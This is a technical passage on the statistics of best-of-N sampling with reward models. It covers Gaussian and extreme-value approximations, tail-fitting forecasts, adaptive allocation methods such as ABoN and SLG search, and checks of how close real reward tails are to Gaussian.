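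A plot of V_N against log N is more informative if V_N is measured in standard deviations. Exponential rewards soon give an almost straight line that rises by one standard deviation per unit of log N. The curve for Gaussian rewards also looks nearly straight up to N = 300, but the fitted slope given earlier is only about 0.40 standard deviations per unit of log N.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics and programming the reward is often 1 for a correct completion and 0 for an incorrect one. If each completion is correct with probability p, the maximum is 0 only when all N fail, so

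V_N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

None of the three types applies here. The top score has a fixed positive probability, so as N grows the maximum soon equals 1 almost every time, and no rescaling gives it a smooth limiting distribution.

A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has μ = p and σ = √(p(1 − p)). For p = 0.1, μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, so the Gaussian formula gives an expected maximum of 0.1 + 0.3c_N.

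| N | True V_N | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

The Gaussian prediction is too high up to N = 6, then too low, and from about N = 450 it exceeds the maximum possible reward of 1. The error is worse for difficult prompts. With p = 0.001, a thousand completions include a correct one 63% of the time, so the expected maximum reward is 0.63, but the Gaussian formula gives 0.10. The formula adds only c_1000 = 3.24 standard deviations to the mean, while the reward of a correct completion is more than 30 above it, because the standard deviation is 0.03.

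For one prompt, the failure probability (1 − p)^N falls exponentially with N. The average over many prompts can fall much more slowly, because prompts with very small p tend to remain unsolved until N is large. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the average failure probability is 1/(N+1). This is also the gap between the expected maximum and 1 for a single prompt whose reward is uniform between 0 and 1.

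### Mixtures of Gaussians

Completions for one prompt often fall into groups, such as correct and incorrect solutions, each with its own score distribution. Faria and Smith saw two humps in the scores for individual prompts with all three reward models they used, so they model rewards as a mixture of two Gaussians. They suggest that training on comparisons causes the humps by pushing the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart.

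A Gaussian's upper tail falls roughly like exp(−(t − μ)²/(2σ²)). Far enough up, the component with the larger σ always has more completions above t, however small its share of the mixture and however low its mean. If the standard deviations are equal, the component with the higher mean dominates instead. When the dominant component has weight w, it supplies about Nw of the N completions. This gives the approximation

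V_N ≈ μ_d + σ_d c_{Nw},

where μ_d and σ_d belong to the dominant component. (Faria and Smith use the extreme-value location constant in place of c.)

Suppose 95% of a prompt's completions have standard Gaussian rewards, and the other 5% have Gaussian rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The overall standard deviation is 1.07, so a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance predicts a V_N of 2.69 at N = 100 and 4.13 at N = 10,000. The true values are about 2.96 and 6.07. At N = 10,000, about 500 completions come from the broad component, and their expected maximum, 2c_500, is also 6.07. At N = 100, only about five do, and 2c_5 is 2.33, which is too low because the maximum often comes from the narrow component.

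Faria and Smith also compared the Gumbel approximation with simulated maxima from a single Gaussian, using 10,000 trials at each N, and found good agreement for N of 32 or more. In a mixture, the wider component supplies only about Nw of the completions, so Nw has to reach 32. If that component has 5% of the completions, N has to be about 640. Even then, the approximation works only if the narrower component has a negligible effect on the expected maximum.

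Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the broader component catches up. Let the narrower component have the higher mean, μ₁ > μ₂ and σ₁ < σ₂. Setting μ₁ + σ₁√(2 log N) equal to μ₂ + σ₂√(2 log N) gives

N* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ).

The exponent makes N* extremely sensitive to the two standard deviations. Yano and colleagues used the reward model RAMO to score Llama-3-8B's solutions to grade-school math problems. Correct solutions had mean −2.8 and variance 0.49, and incorrect ones had mean −4.0 and variance 1.4, which gives an N* of about 22. For another reward model and harder problems, correct solutions had mean 0.29 and variance 42, and incorrect ones had mean −6.1 and variance 48. This puts N* above 10^30, so the broader component's eventual dominance doesn't matter in practice.

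The formula also places the crossover at too small an N, because √(2 log N) overstates c_N. With the exact c_N, the crossover for the RAMO figures is at about 94 completions from each group instead of 22. Yano and colleagues describe N* as a leading-order scale, not an exact optimum.

### Rescaling the scores

Applying a strictly increasing function to a prompt's scores doesn't change which completion is selected, but it usually changes the expected maximum and can change the type of extreme-value limit.

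Any continuous reward distribution becomes uniform when each score is replaced by its quantile u. Best-of-N selects the same completion on each of the following four scales.

| Score | Distribution | V_100 |
|---|---|---|
| u | Uniform | 0.99 |
| Φ⁻¹(u) | Gaussian | 2.51 |
| −log(1 − u) | Exponential | 5.19 |
| 1/(1 − u) | Power law, a = 1 | Infinite |

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the last of these transformations on purpose. Its rewards r lie between 0 and 1, but the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring power-law tails, needs unbounded data. The method therefore applies the estimator to 1/(1 − r), which turns a bounded tail into a power-law tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) looks for the highest p among many queries, where p is the probability that a query elicits a given behaviour from a model. It works with −log(−log p), whose maxima its authors expect to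 approximately follow a Gumbel distribution.

Only a linear rescaling, such as converting the scores to standard deviations from the mean, keeps Gaussian rewards Gaussian. The sigmoid function, a common nonlinear rescaling, squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1. If the original scores are Gaussian, the maximum of the squeezed scores still has a Gumbel limit because so few completions score close to 1, so a ceiling on the scores does not by itself imply the Weibull type.

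The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose the best of N completions always scores 3 under policy A, but scores 0 or 5 with equal probability under policy B. A has the higher V_N, 3 against 2.5. After exponentiating every score, A has a V_N of 20.1 and B has 74.7. Each policy still returns the same completions, because selection depends only on the ranking of the scores, but a training method that maximizes V_N would now favor B. A developer who trains on V_N therefore has to decide how much the differences between scores should count.

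Preference training gives the raw scores some meaning, because the difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a person will choose one response over the other. A nonlinear rescaling that preserves the ranking would make those predictions wrong, but it wouldn't change how rank relates to true quality. Heavy-tailed scores are therefore a different problem from heavy-tailed errors in the reward model.

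### What it means to call a reward model Gaussian

Rescaling can make the claim that a reward model is Gaussian trivially true, because Φ⁻¹(F(R)) is exactly Gaussian for any one prompt with continuous scores. This doesn't help predict V_N, since the transformation requires all of F, including the upper tail that the prediction is supposed to supply. One fixed transformation generally won't work for every prompt either, because the shape of F varies between prompts. The claim is meaningful only for a scale chosen in advance, such as the reward model's raw output. Whether it holds also depends on the policy that generates the completions, which changes with training.

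The claim also needs a range of quantiles. Gui and colleagues show that a small sampling budget gives little information about the extreme tail, and their argument holds for bounded rewards too. If two distributions agree at every quantile below 1 − δ, their values of V_N differ by at most a fraction 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the reward range. For δ = 0.001, this bound is about 1% of the range at N = 10 but 63% at N = 1,000. Checking that rewards match a Gaussian up to the 99.9th percentile therefore supports a forecast for N = 10, but a forecast for N = 10,000 depends on the unchecked tail above that percentile.

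The lower part of the reward distribution hardly affects V_N at large N, so it need not be Gaussian. Li and colleagues report that the main body of reward distributions is often skewed, while the upper tail stays close to a truncated Gaussian. The skewed body would distort a forecast based on a Gaussian fitted to the overall mean and variance, which is a reason to fit only the upper tail.

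## Predicting best-of-N reward from a small sample

A forecast based only on the upper tail still uses V_N = μ + σ c_N, but μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian whose upper tail matches that of the rewards. In February 2026, Li, Qian and Mou showed how to estimate μ and σ from the highest few of m sampled rewards. They then used the forecasts to decide which partly written responses should get more samples.

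### Fitting a Gaussian to the highest rewards

The top quarter of a Gaussian sample has a higher mean and a smaller spread than the whole sample, by amounts that depend only on where the cut falls. Let α be the share of rewards in the tail, and let z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), the level that a standard Gaussian draw Z exceeds with probability α. The derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t), so the integral of tφ(t) from z upward is φ(z). Dividing by the tail's probability gives the tail's mean:

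λ = E[Z | Z ≥ z] = φ(z)/α.

Integrating by parts shows that the average of Z² in the tail is 1 + zλ. Subtracting λ² gives the tail's variance:

δ = Var[Z | Z ≥ z] = 1 + zλ − λ².

A Gaussian reward is μ + σZ, so its top-α tail has mean μ + σλ and standard deviation σ√δ. The method measures this mean and standard deviation, then solves for μ and σ.

1. Sample m completions for the prompt and score them.
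2. Keep the αm highest rewards, rounding up.
3. Compute the mean M and standard deviation s of those rewards.
4. Set σ = s/√δ and μ = M − λσ.
5. Predict V_N = μ + σ c_N for any N.

The fitted μ can lie far from the prompt's actual average reward, because the discarded rewards have no influence on it. Substituting step 4 into step 5 gives the forecast directly in terms of the tail:

V_N ≈ M + s (c_N − λ)/√δ.

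Li and colleagues use this form as a training objective in their May 2026 paper. The two papers define α differently. The February paper assumes that the top α of rewards is Gaussian and fits the top α/2, while the May paper assumes that the top 2α is Gaussian and fits the top α. Here, α is the share of rewards used in the fit, as in the May paper. Both papers assume a Gaussian region twice as large as the fitted one because the cut-off is estimated from a sample and can fall below its true value.

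### A worked example

Suppose 64 completions for one prompt have been scored, and the highest 16 rewards have mean 8.0 and standard deviation 1.5. For α = 0.25, z is 0.674, λ is 1.271 and δ is 0.242, so √δ is 0.492. Then

σ = 1.5/0.492 ≈ 3.05,
μ = 8.0 − 1.271 × 3.05 ≈ 4.12.

With c_128 = 2.595, the predicted expected maximum for 128 completions is 4.12 + 3.05 × 2.595, or about 12.0.

Under the fitted Gaussian, the cut-off for the top quarter of rewards is μ + σz, or about 6.18. The method doesn't use this cut-off to estimate μ or σ, so comparing it with the sixteenth-highest reward is an easy way to check the fit. If the two are far apart, either the tail has a different shape or the sample is unrepresentative.

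The forecast is sensitive to s, which the direct formula multiplies by (2.595 − 1.271)/0.492, or 2.69. A 10% error in s, or 0.15, moves the forecast by about 0.4. Computing s by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 16, as Li and colleagues do, rather than by 15 lowers s by about 3% and the forecast by about 0.13.

### How much the forecast varies from sample to sample

An estimate of s from sixteen rewards is usually less accurate than that. For an exactly Gaussian tail, the standard error of s is about 24% under the usual large-sample approximation. Including the error in M, the standard error of the forecast is then about 1.25. Going from 64 to 128 completions raises the predicted reward by only 0.77, so a developer can't reliably predict from a single fit of this size how much one prompt will gain from doubling N. Averaging over many prompts reduces the random part of the error.

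The error grows as N increases further beyond the sample size, because the multiplier of s rises with c_N. The figures below continue the example.

| N | Predicted V_N | Change if s is 10% higher | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12.0 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 0.79 | 2.1 |

Fitting a smaller tail assumes less about the distribution's shape but uses fewer rewards. The next table gives the constants for three choices of α, with approximate standard errors for a forecast of V_128 from 64 rewards.

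| α | z | λ | √δ | Rewards in the fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.674 | 1.271 | 0.492 | 16 | 0.41σ |
| 0.20 | 0.842 | 1.400 | 0.468 | 13 | 0.43σ |
| 0.10 | 1.282 | 1.755 | 0.411 | 7 | 0.49σ |

If the whole distribution were Gaussian, a fit to all 64 rewards would have a standard error of about 0.26σ. Discarding three quarters of the sample therefore makes the estimate considerably less precise, and is worthwhile only when the lower rewards would distort the fit.

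### The error bound and its assumption

Li, Qian and Mou prove a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − p, and provided m is at least a constant multiple of log(1/p), the gap between the forecast and the true V_N is at most

C · ( √(log N · log(1/p) / m) + (1 − α)^N ).

The first term comes from sampling. Errors in the estimated μ and σ shrink like 1/√m, and the error in σ is multiplied by c_N, which is at most √(2 log N). Because this bound grows slowly, extrapolating to a much larger N requires only a moderate increase in m. For example, going from N = 100 to N = 10,000 doubles log N, so doubling m keeps this term about the same.

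The second term comes from the part of the distribution below the Gaussian region. The method ignores the shape of this part, which affects the maximum only if all N draws fall there. At α = 0.25, the term (1 − α)^N is 0.10 for N = 8 and about 10^−16 for N = 128. In the May paper, Li and colleagues tighten it to (1 − 2α)^N by using the full width of the Gaussian region. Sampling error is the main source of error at the values of N for which anyone would want a forecast.

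The constant C depends on α, σ and a bound on the rewards' second moment, so the theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't give a margin of error for a particular prompt. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the tail is exactly Gaussian. When the tail has another shape, there is a further error that increasing m doesn't remove.

Exponential rewards with mean 1 show how large this error can be. Suppose m is so large that M and s are exact. The top quarter of rewards then has mean 2.39 and standard deviation 1, and the fit predicts 5.08 at N = 128, where the true value is 5.43. At N = 10,000 it predicts 7.64, but the true value is 9.79. For rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the fit overestimates instead, predicting 1.07 at N = 128, which is above the highest possible reward.

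A smaller α helps if m is large enough. With exponential rewards, fitting the top tenth instead of the top quarter cuts the shortfall at N = 128 from 0.35 to 0.09, but at N = 10,000 the shortfall is still 1.39.

### Why resampling cannot replace a tail model

A developer can avoid assumptions about the tail by reusing the observed rewards. The subset averages from the earlier four-completion example give an unbiased estimate of V_N, but only for N up to m.

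Drawing from the observed rewards with replacement allows any N, but the estimate can never exceed the sample maximum, which averages V_64 when m = 64. With N = 128, 87% of the resampled sets include that maximum. Under the Gaussian in the worked example, V_64 is 11.3, V_128 is 12.0 and V_10,000 is 15.9. By symmetry, a fresh batch of 64 completions would beat the best of the first 64 half the time.

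Adding noise to the resampled rewards gets past the sample maximum. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, estimate each prompt's reward distribution this way. Their method simulates a reward by picking an observed one at random and adding Gaussian noise, which amounts to placing a small bell curve on every observation (a kernel density estimate). The standard deviation of the noise follows Scott's rule, a common default equal to the sample standard deviation times d^(−1/5), where d is the number of observed rewards. With d = 90, the noise has 0.41 times the sample standard deviation. (The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, which would make the noise about 2.5 times as large as the spread of the data.)

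This approach handles skewed and multimodal distributions, both of which Raman and colleagues saw in their data. But it is poorly suited to long extrapolations. The noise inflates the variance by about 17%, which tends to push forecasts up at moderate N. When N is far larger than the sample, the highest simulated rewards are the highest observed rewards plus noise, so for Gaussian rewards the forecast grows at less than half the correct rate.

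### Dividing completions among prompts

Forecasts for individual prompts can help a system divide a fixed number of completions among several prompts. If every prompt's tail is Gaussian, one more completion for a prompt that already has n adds roughly σ/(n√(2 log n)) to its expected maximum. The sum of the expected maxima is highest when this gain is the same for every prompt, so each prompt should receive completions roughly in proportion to its σ, regardless of its μ.

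The benefit is often small because the expected maximum changes slowly with n. For two prompts with standard deviations 3 and 1 and 200 completions to divide between them, the best split is about 146 to 54. An even split, which is best-of-100 on both prompts, already puts the sum of the two expected maxima about 10 above the sum of the means, and the best split adds about 0.17 more.

Adaptive allocation can help more when rewards are pass/fail. Raman and colleagues give an example with 50 completions and two prompts, one that the model answers correctly 95% of the time and one that it answers correctly 5% of the time. Splitting the completions evenly gives an expected total reward of 1.72 out of 2. Trying each prompt ten times, then giving the other 30 completions to any prompt that still has no correct answer, gives 1.87. Most of the improvement comes from stopping once a prompt has a correct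 answer, because its reward can't rise further.

Their method, Adaptive Best-of-N (ABoN), applies this idea to continuous rewards. It samples d completions for each prompt and estimates each prompt's reward distribution as described above. It then uses simulation to estimate how much each further completion would improve the best reward so far, and assigns the remaining completions one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. This greedy rule is optimal for the estimated distributions because a prompt's expected gain from another completion can only shrink as it receives more completions. The language model runs in two parallel rounds, which limits the delay for the user.

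Raman and colleagues tested ABoN on AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, with four language models and three reward models. In the main experiment, each batch had five prompts and an average of 120 completions per prompt. ABoN used 90 completions per prompt for exploration, which left only 150 of the batch's 600 to allocate adaptively. No prompt could receive more than 240 completions, so the density estimate never had to extrapolate to three times its sample size.

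The researchers compared the sum of the five best rewards under ABoN with the sum under an even split, counting a tie as half a win. The median win rate over 50 batches was between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on the pair of models, and ABoN won more than half the time on 76% to 100% of the batches. The lowest median came from a pair whose reward distributions were mostly skewed toward low scores. Increasing the batch size from 3 prompts to 20 raised the average win rate by as much as 0.15.

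Raman and colleagues also conclude that ABoN competes with even splits that have 20% more completions. Their evidence is the average size of the largest even split that ABoN matches or beats, with medians of 148 to 153 completions per prompt. This measure inflates the result for any method, because its definition uses the same random draws for both sides. An even split of 120 ties with a larger one whenever the extra draws produce no new maximum for any of the five prompts. With continuous rewards and the paper's cap of 240, an even split of 120 would itself score about 148. The win rates are better evidence, and they suggest a consistent but modest advantage.

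### Choosing which partial response to continue

Li, Qian and Mou use their forecasts to choose among possible openings of a response to a single prompt. In a mathematics problem, one opening may set up a workable approach and another may lead to a dead end. Each opening has its own distribution of final rewards, and so its own μ, σ and V_N. Their algorithm, Scaling-Law Guided (SLG) search, tries to find the opening with the highest V_N and spends most of the remaining computation on it.

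1. Generate K openings. In the experiments, an opening is the first 100 tokens (words or word fragments) of a response.
2. Complete each opening m times and score the results.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the upper tail of each opening's rewards and predict its V_N.
4. Use the remaining N − Km completions to continue the opening with the highest prediction.
5. Return the highest-scoring response from either round.

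A Gaussian model shows why this can beat ordinary best-of-N. Suppose the openings' mean rewards have standard deviation σ₀, and the rewards for any one opening have standard deviation σ₁. Best-of-N draws a new opening every time, so its rewards have standard deviation √(σ₀² + σ₁²), and its expected gain over the average is c_N√(σ₀² + σ₁²). A search that could first find the best opening and then the best continuation would gain nearly c_N(σ₀ + σ₁), which is larger unless the opening has no effect on the reward (σ₀ = 0) or determines it completely (σ₁ = 0).

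When σ₀ = σ₁ and N = 1,000, best-of-N gains 4.58σ₀. The settings in Li and colleagues' proof call for about 72 openings with 7 completions each, and the search is then guaranteed to gain at least 5.26σ₀ by their formula. Best-of-N would need about 6,000 completions to match that. However, this calculation avoids the hardest part of the problem by assuming that every opening has the same known spread, so the algorithm only has to compare average rewards and needs no tail fit.

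When openings have different spreads and K = N/(2m), rounded down, SLG search falls short of an ideal search by at most a constant times log N/√m. The ideal search knows every V_N in advance but has a budget of only N/(2m). This gap approaches zero as N grows if m grows faster than (log N)². The practical schedule sets m near (log N)³/5, which gives 20 completions per opening at N = 100 and 65 at N = 1,000.

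These samples are small for a tail fit, and choosing the highest of several noisy forecasts favors openings whose V_N the fit has overestimated. At N = 1,000, the schedule uses eight openings, and fitting the top fifth of 65 rewards gives each forecast a standard error of about 0.6σ. If all eight openings were equally good, the highest forecast would exceed the true value by more than 0.8σ on average. This error doesn't inflate the final response's reward, which comes from actual samples, but the algorithm can easily pass over the best opening.

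### Search results on competition mathematics

The experiments used problems from the AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 mathematics competitions. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored them. For each method, Li and colleagues summed the highest rewards on each problem. They report that SLG search had the higher total in every setting, for N from 100 to 1,000. The following results are for the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

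| Model | N | SLG search | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 300 | 59.5 | 36.9 (best-of-N) |
| Llama 1B | 500 | 91.2 | 61.5 (choosing the opening by mean reward) |
| Llama 1B | 1,000 | 120.2 | 92.9 (best-of-N) |
| Qwen 7B | 1,000 | 256.0 | 247.1 (best-of-N) |

At N = 1,000 the gain is about 0.9 reward points per problem for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger. The first row shows the best combination of K and m tested at that budget, so the comparison favors the method. The second row is the most informative about the tail fit, because both methods concentrate on one opening but choose it differently. The advantage over best-of-N also persisted with a second Skywork reward model.

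Part of the advantage over best-of-N may come from an additional screening step. When K is no larger than m, as is the case for every budget in the published schedule, the algorithm first generates m openings, completes each once, and keeps the K with the highest rewards for the tail fit.

The paper's claims about saved computation are harder to accept because its numbers conflict. It reports that on AIME 2024, SLG search with 500 completions matched best-of-1,000 for the 7B model, with totals of 338.1 and 337.9, but it also gives the best-of-1,000 total for the same model and problems as 247.1. For the 1B model, it reports a total of 119.8 for best-of-700 and 92.9 for best-of-1,000, although more completions should not lower the total. The higher figures may belong to another problem set. Until the conflict is resolved, the claim that SLG search halves the computation on AIME 2024 lacks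 support.

These totals are sums of reward-model scores, not counts of correct answers, even though every problem has a known answer. When scores vary more among incorrect solutions than correct ones, as in the RAMO example from Yano and colleagues, a higher maximum score can come with lower accuracy. SLG search could add to this risk because, at large N, its forecast weights σ more heavily than μ. It therefore favors openings with widely varying scores, whether the variation comes from solution quality or reward-model errors. Li and colleagues leave the effect of reward-model errors on their forecasts to future work.

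## How close real reward tails are to Gaussian

The forecasts in the previous section assume that the highest rewards for a prompt follow the upper tail of a Gaussian. Published measurements for a few models support this assumption between about the 80th and 99th percentiles. They provide much less evidence about rewards above the 99th percentile, where nearly every best-of-512 winner lies.

### How a quantile-quantile plot tests the assumption

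A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot compares observed rewards with the values that a Gaussian sample of the same size would typically contain. To draw one, sort the n rewards for a prompt from lowest to highest and plot the i-th reward against

q_i = Φ⁻¹((i − ½)/n).

In a normal Q-Q plot of 64 rewards, the highest reward is at 2.42 on the horizontal axis and the sixteenth-highest is at 0.70. If the rewards are Gaussian, the points lie close to the line μ + σq, where q is the horizontal position, so the intercept of a fitted line estimates μ and its slope estimates σ. You can test only the upper tail by fitting the line to the points above a chosen quantile, without changing their horizontal positions.

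If the points curve upward at the right-hand end, the tail is longer than a Gaussian's and forecasts for large N will be too low. If they flatten out, forecasts will be too high. The usual summary of the fit is R², the share of the plotted rewards' variance that the line explains. An R² of 1 means the plot is perfectly straight, but a lower value doesn't show which way it bends.

### Two sets of tail fits

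In their February 2026 paper, Li and colleagues took two partly written solutions to a competition mathematics problem and had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete each one 5,000 times. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the completions. A Gaussian fitted to all the rewards gave R² values of 0.985 and 0.971. A truncated Gaussian fitted to the top 20% gave 0.996 and 0.999.

These two tails are very close to Gaussian. If the fit fixes the tail's share at 20%, as the forecasting method does, an exactly exponential tail would give an R² of only about 0.98. The paper also shows histograms for nine more partial solutions. Their lower parts are irregular and their upper tails follow the fitted curve, but a histogram is a weak test of the highest few rewards. All eleven cases use the same language model and reward model. Each starts from a fixed opening, whereas ordinary best-of-N draws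 a new opening for each sample. The rewards for a whole prompt are therefore a mixture over openings, and a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads can have a longer tail than a single Gaussian.

In their May 2026 paper, Li and colleagues sampled 256 completions for each of 500 instruction-following prompts and fitted a line to each prompt's Q-Q plot between quantiles 0.80 and 0.99. They did this for the original Llama model and three trained versions of it. One version was trained with GRPO, and the other two, TEA and Prefix-TEA, with objectives derived from the Gaussian tail fit.

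| Policy | Median R² | Mean R² | 10th percentile of R² | Prompts with R² of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.980 | 0.962 | 0.931 | 82.0% |
| GRPO | 0.980 | 0.963 | 0.937 | 85.4% |
| TEA | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.939 | 86.0% |
| Prefix-TEA | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.936 | 85.8% |

Training barely changed the quality of the fit. That matters for any method that relies on the tail model throughout training.

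### What a high R² can establish

A Q-Q plot compares two sorted lists, so both coordinates always rise together and R² is high for almost any smooth distribution. The next table shows the results of the May paper's test on four exact distributions, with no sampling noise. It also shows each fitted line's value when extended to N = 512, where c_N is 3.04.

| Reward distribution | R², quantiles 0.80 to 0.99 | V_512 from the fitted line | True V_512 |
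|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1.000 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.992 | 5.72 | 6.82 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 0.953 | 5.14 | 10.84 |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.939 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

An exponential tail has an R² above the measured median of 0.980, although the forecast for it is 1.1 too low. Even the power law passes the 0.95 threshold, though its forecast is less than half the true value. Sampling noise lowers R² for every distribution, including the Gaussian, so an R² of 0.98 from 256 completions is compatible with either a Gaussian or an exponential tail. The May results show that the upper tails are smooth and without large jumps for most prompts, which is a weaker property than being Gaussian.

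Another limitation is that the fit stops at the 99th percentile. At N = 512, 99.4% of winners come from above that percentile, and half come from above the 99.86th. The fit therefore tests the region that supplies the data for a forecast, but very little of the region being forecast. It could not go much further with 256 completions, since only two or three rewards per prompt lie above the 99th percentile.

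The February samples extend higher, with about seven of each 5,000 rewards above the 99.86th percentile. But 950 of the 1,000 rewards in each tail fit lie below the 99th percentile, so they largely determine R². Examining the highest few dozen rewards separately would be more informative than the overall R².

### Other models and reward models

In their study of how reward gains grow with the amount of preference data, Aouad and colleagues drew Q-Q plots of the rewards for four prompts. They chose the prompts without looking at the rewards, sampled 8,192 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. The plots depart systematically from the Gaussian line, particularly in the tails. All four distributions are skewed toward low scores, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22 (a Gaussian has zero). The most skewed, for a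 prompt about motivational stories, also has an excess kurtosis of 1.19, which indicates heavier tails overall than a Gaussian's.

These plots are evidence against the whole distribution being Gaussian, but they don't directly contradict the tail fits. Aouad and colleagues matched each Gaussian to the mean and standard deviation of all 8,192 scores, so a long lower tail could move the whole reference line. The upper points could still lie on a different straight line, which is all the tail method requires. Fitting a line to the top fifth of the same data would be a better test than either of Li and colleagues' studies, because these data include about eleven rewards per prompt above the 99.86th percentile.

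A few very poor completions can produce this kind of skew. *BEACON* (2025), which proposes a rule for when to stop sampling, plots Nemotron rewards for individual prompts. Many of the distributions are roughly Gaussian, but occasionally most completions score well and a few score far lower. Such outliers inflate the standard deviation of the whole sample but leave the top quarter unchanged.

The shape also depends on the reward model. Yano and colleagues scored the same pools of mathematics solutions with six reward models. For incorrect solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to MATH problems, the skewness ranged from −1.3 with RAMO to 0.41 with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama. The skewness for this Skywork model, which Li and colleagues used in their tail fits, stayed between −0.41 and 0.41 in every group that Yano and colleagues report, while several other models gave values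 near −1. Skewness describes the whole distribution, so this doesn't show that the other models have less Gaussian upper tails, but it is a reason not to generalise from one reward model.

Yano and colleagues also applied the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the gap between the observed and fitted distributions and gives extra weight to the tails. For MATH solutions by Pythia-12B, scored by a small Skywork model, a Gaussian passed for 45% of the sets of correct solutions and 23% of the sets of incorrect ones. A skewed Gaussian passed for 65% and 43%. These fits cover whole distributions too. The pass rate also depends on sample size, because the test can reject a fit over a trivial departure if the sample is large, or miss a serious departure if it is small.

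*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Kwa and colleagues of two reward models, based on Pythia-1.4B and Starling-7B. They used the Hill estimator and an adversarial search for high-scoring text, and concluded that both models were light-tailed. This makes a power law less likely but doesn't rule out an exponential tail, which is also light.

Real scores also tie, which Gaussian draws never do. Gui and colleagues found that in the median setting with a learned reward model, 73.2% of prompts had at least one tied score, but only 7.0% had a tie at the cut-off for the top four. Ties are therefore a minor problem in the upper tail for most prompts.

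### A rare group of much better completions

The tail fit can fail badly even when the sampled rewards look Gaussian. Suppose 99% of a prompt's completions have standard Gaussian rewards, and the other 1% use a better approach and have Gaussian rewards with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. A developer scores a pilot sample of 64 completions, fits the top quarter of the rewards, and uses the fit to forecast the best-of-512 reward.

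The pilot misses the better group with probability 0.99^64, or 53%. When it does, its rewards are an ordinary Gaussian sample, so no goodness-of-fit test on them could detect the better group, and the forecast of V_512 is about 3.0. A set of 512 completions includes at least one member of the better group with probability 1 − 0.99^512, or 99.4%, and about five on average, so the true V_512 is about 7.1.

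If the pilot does include the group, the forecast is unstable. When one of the 64 completions uses the better approach and gets a reward of 6, the forecast is typically about 6.0. With two such completions, it is about 7.7. The developer could therefore get 3.0, 6.0 or 7.7 for the same prompt, depending on whether zero, one or two completions happened to use the better approach.

A developer who relied on R² might miss the problem even with more data. For this mixture, a line fitted to the exact quantiles from 0.80 to 0.99 has an R² of about 0.97. Changing the better group's mean to 10 or 100 barely affects R², because nearly all of that group lies above the 99th percentile, outside the fitted range.

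Faria and Smith saw two humps in real rewards, so mixtures do occur in practice, but not every mixture is a problem. When the better hump holds a third of the completions, the top quarter falls mostly inside it and a tail fit can work well. The fit is risky when the better group is smaller than the fitted tail, especially if the pilot is likely to miss that group, as with a difficult problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. A small group can also consist of bad completions that the reward model overrates. Gui and colleagues note that such a minority can determine the top quantiles.

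### Checking forecasts against held-out completions

The February paper's experiments test the forecasts only indirectly, through the rewards that the search algorithm finds. A developer can test the forecasts directly by comparing predicted and measured values of V_N as N increases.

1. Choose a few hundred prompts typical of the intended use, and sample a large pool of completions for each, such as 2,112.
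2. Set aside 64 completions at random as the pilot. Fit the tail to these and predict V_N at N = 64, 128, 256 and 512.
3. Estimate V_N at the same values of N from the other 2,048 completions.
4. Subtract the measured value from the forecast for each prompt, and average the differences separately at each N.

Step 3 can use the subset average from the first section. With L held-out completions, and r_(i) as the i-th lowest of their rewards, it equals

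Σ r_(i) · C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(L, N), summed from i = N to L,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that r_(i) is the highest reward in a random subset, since the other N − 1 members must come from the i − 1 lower rewards. For the four rewards in the first section and N = 2, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which gives 1.9 as before. Aouad and colleagues use this estimator with their pools of 8,192 responses.

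A single prompt's forecast for N = 512 has a standard error of about 0.5σ, so a miss on one prompt is weak evidence against the fit. Over 200 prompts, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.04σ, well below the 0.22σ gained by going from 256 to 512 completions, so a bias large enough to affect the choice of N would be detectable. An average difference near zero at every N supports the fit over that range, but one that widens steadily with N indicates that the fitted tail has the wrong shape. In the rare-group example, the average forecast at N = 512 would be more than 2 points too low.

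The average can hide errors of opposite sign, so plotting the differences for individual prompts and separating easy tasks from hard ones helps. Refitting the held-out pools with several tail sizes α also helps. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* recommends this kind of threshold-stability check alongside a goodness-of-fit test. With a Gaussian tail, the fitted σ is the same for every α, apart from noise. With exponential rewards of mean 1, σ rises from 2.03 at α = 0.25 to 2.43 at α = 0.10, and with uniform rewards it falls by about half.

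The held-out check works only for values of N that the pools are large enough to test. With 2,048 held-out completions per pool, a type of completion that occurs once in 10,000 is absent from about 81% of pools, but best-of-10,000 would include it 63% of the time. A developer who plans to use N = 10,000 needs pools of more than 10,000 completions for at least some prompts, and should sample new pools after any training that changes the policy.

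## Training for best-of-N without a tail model

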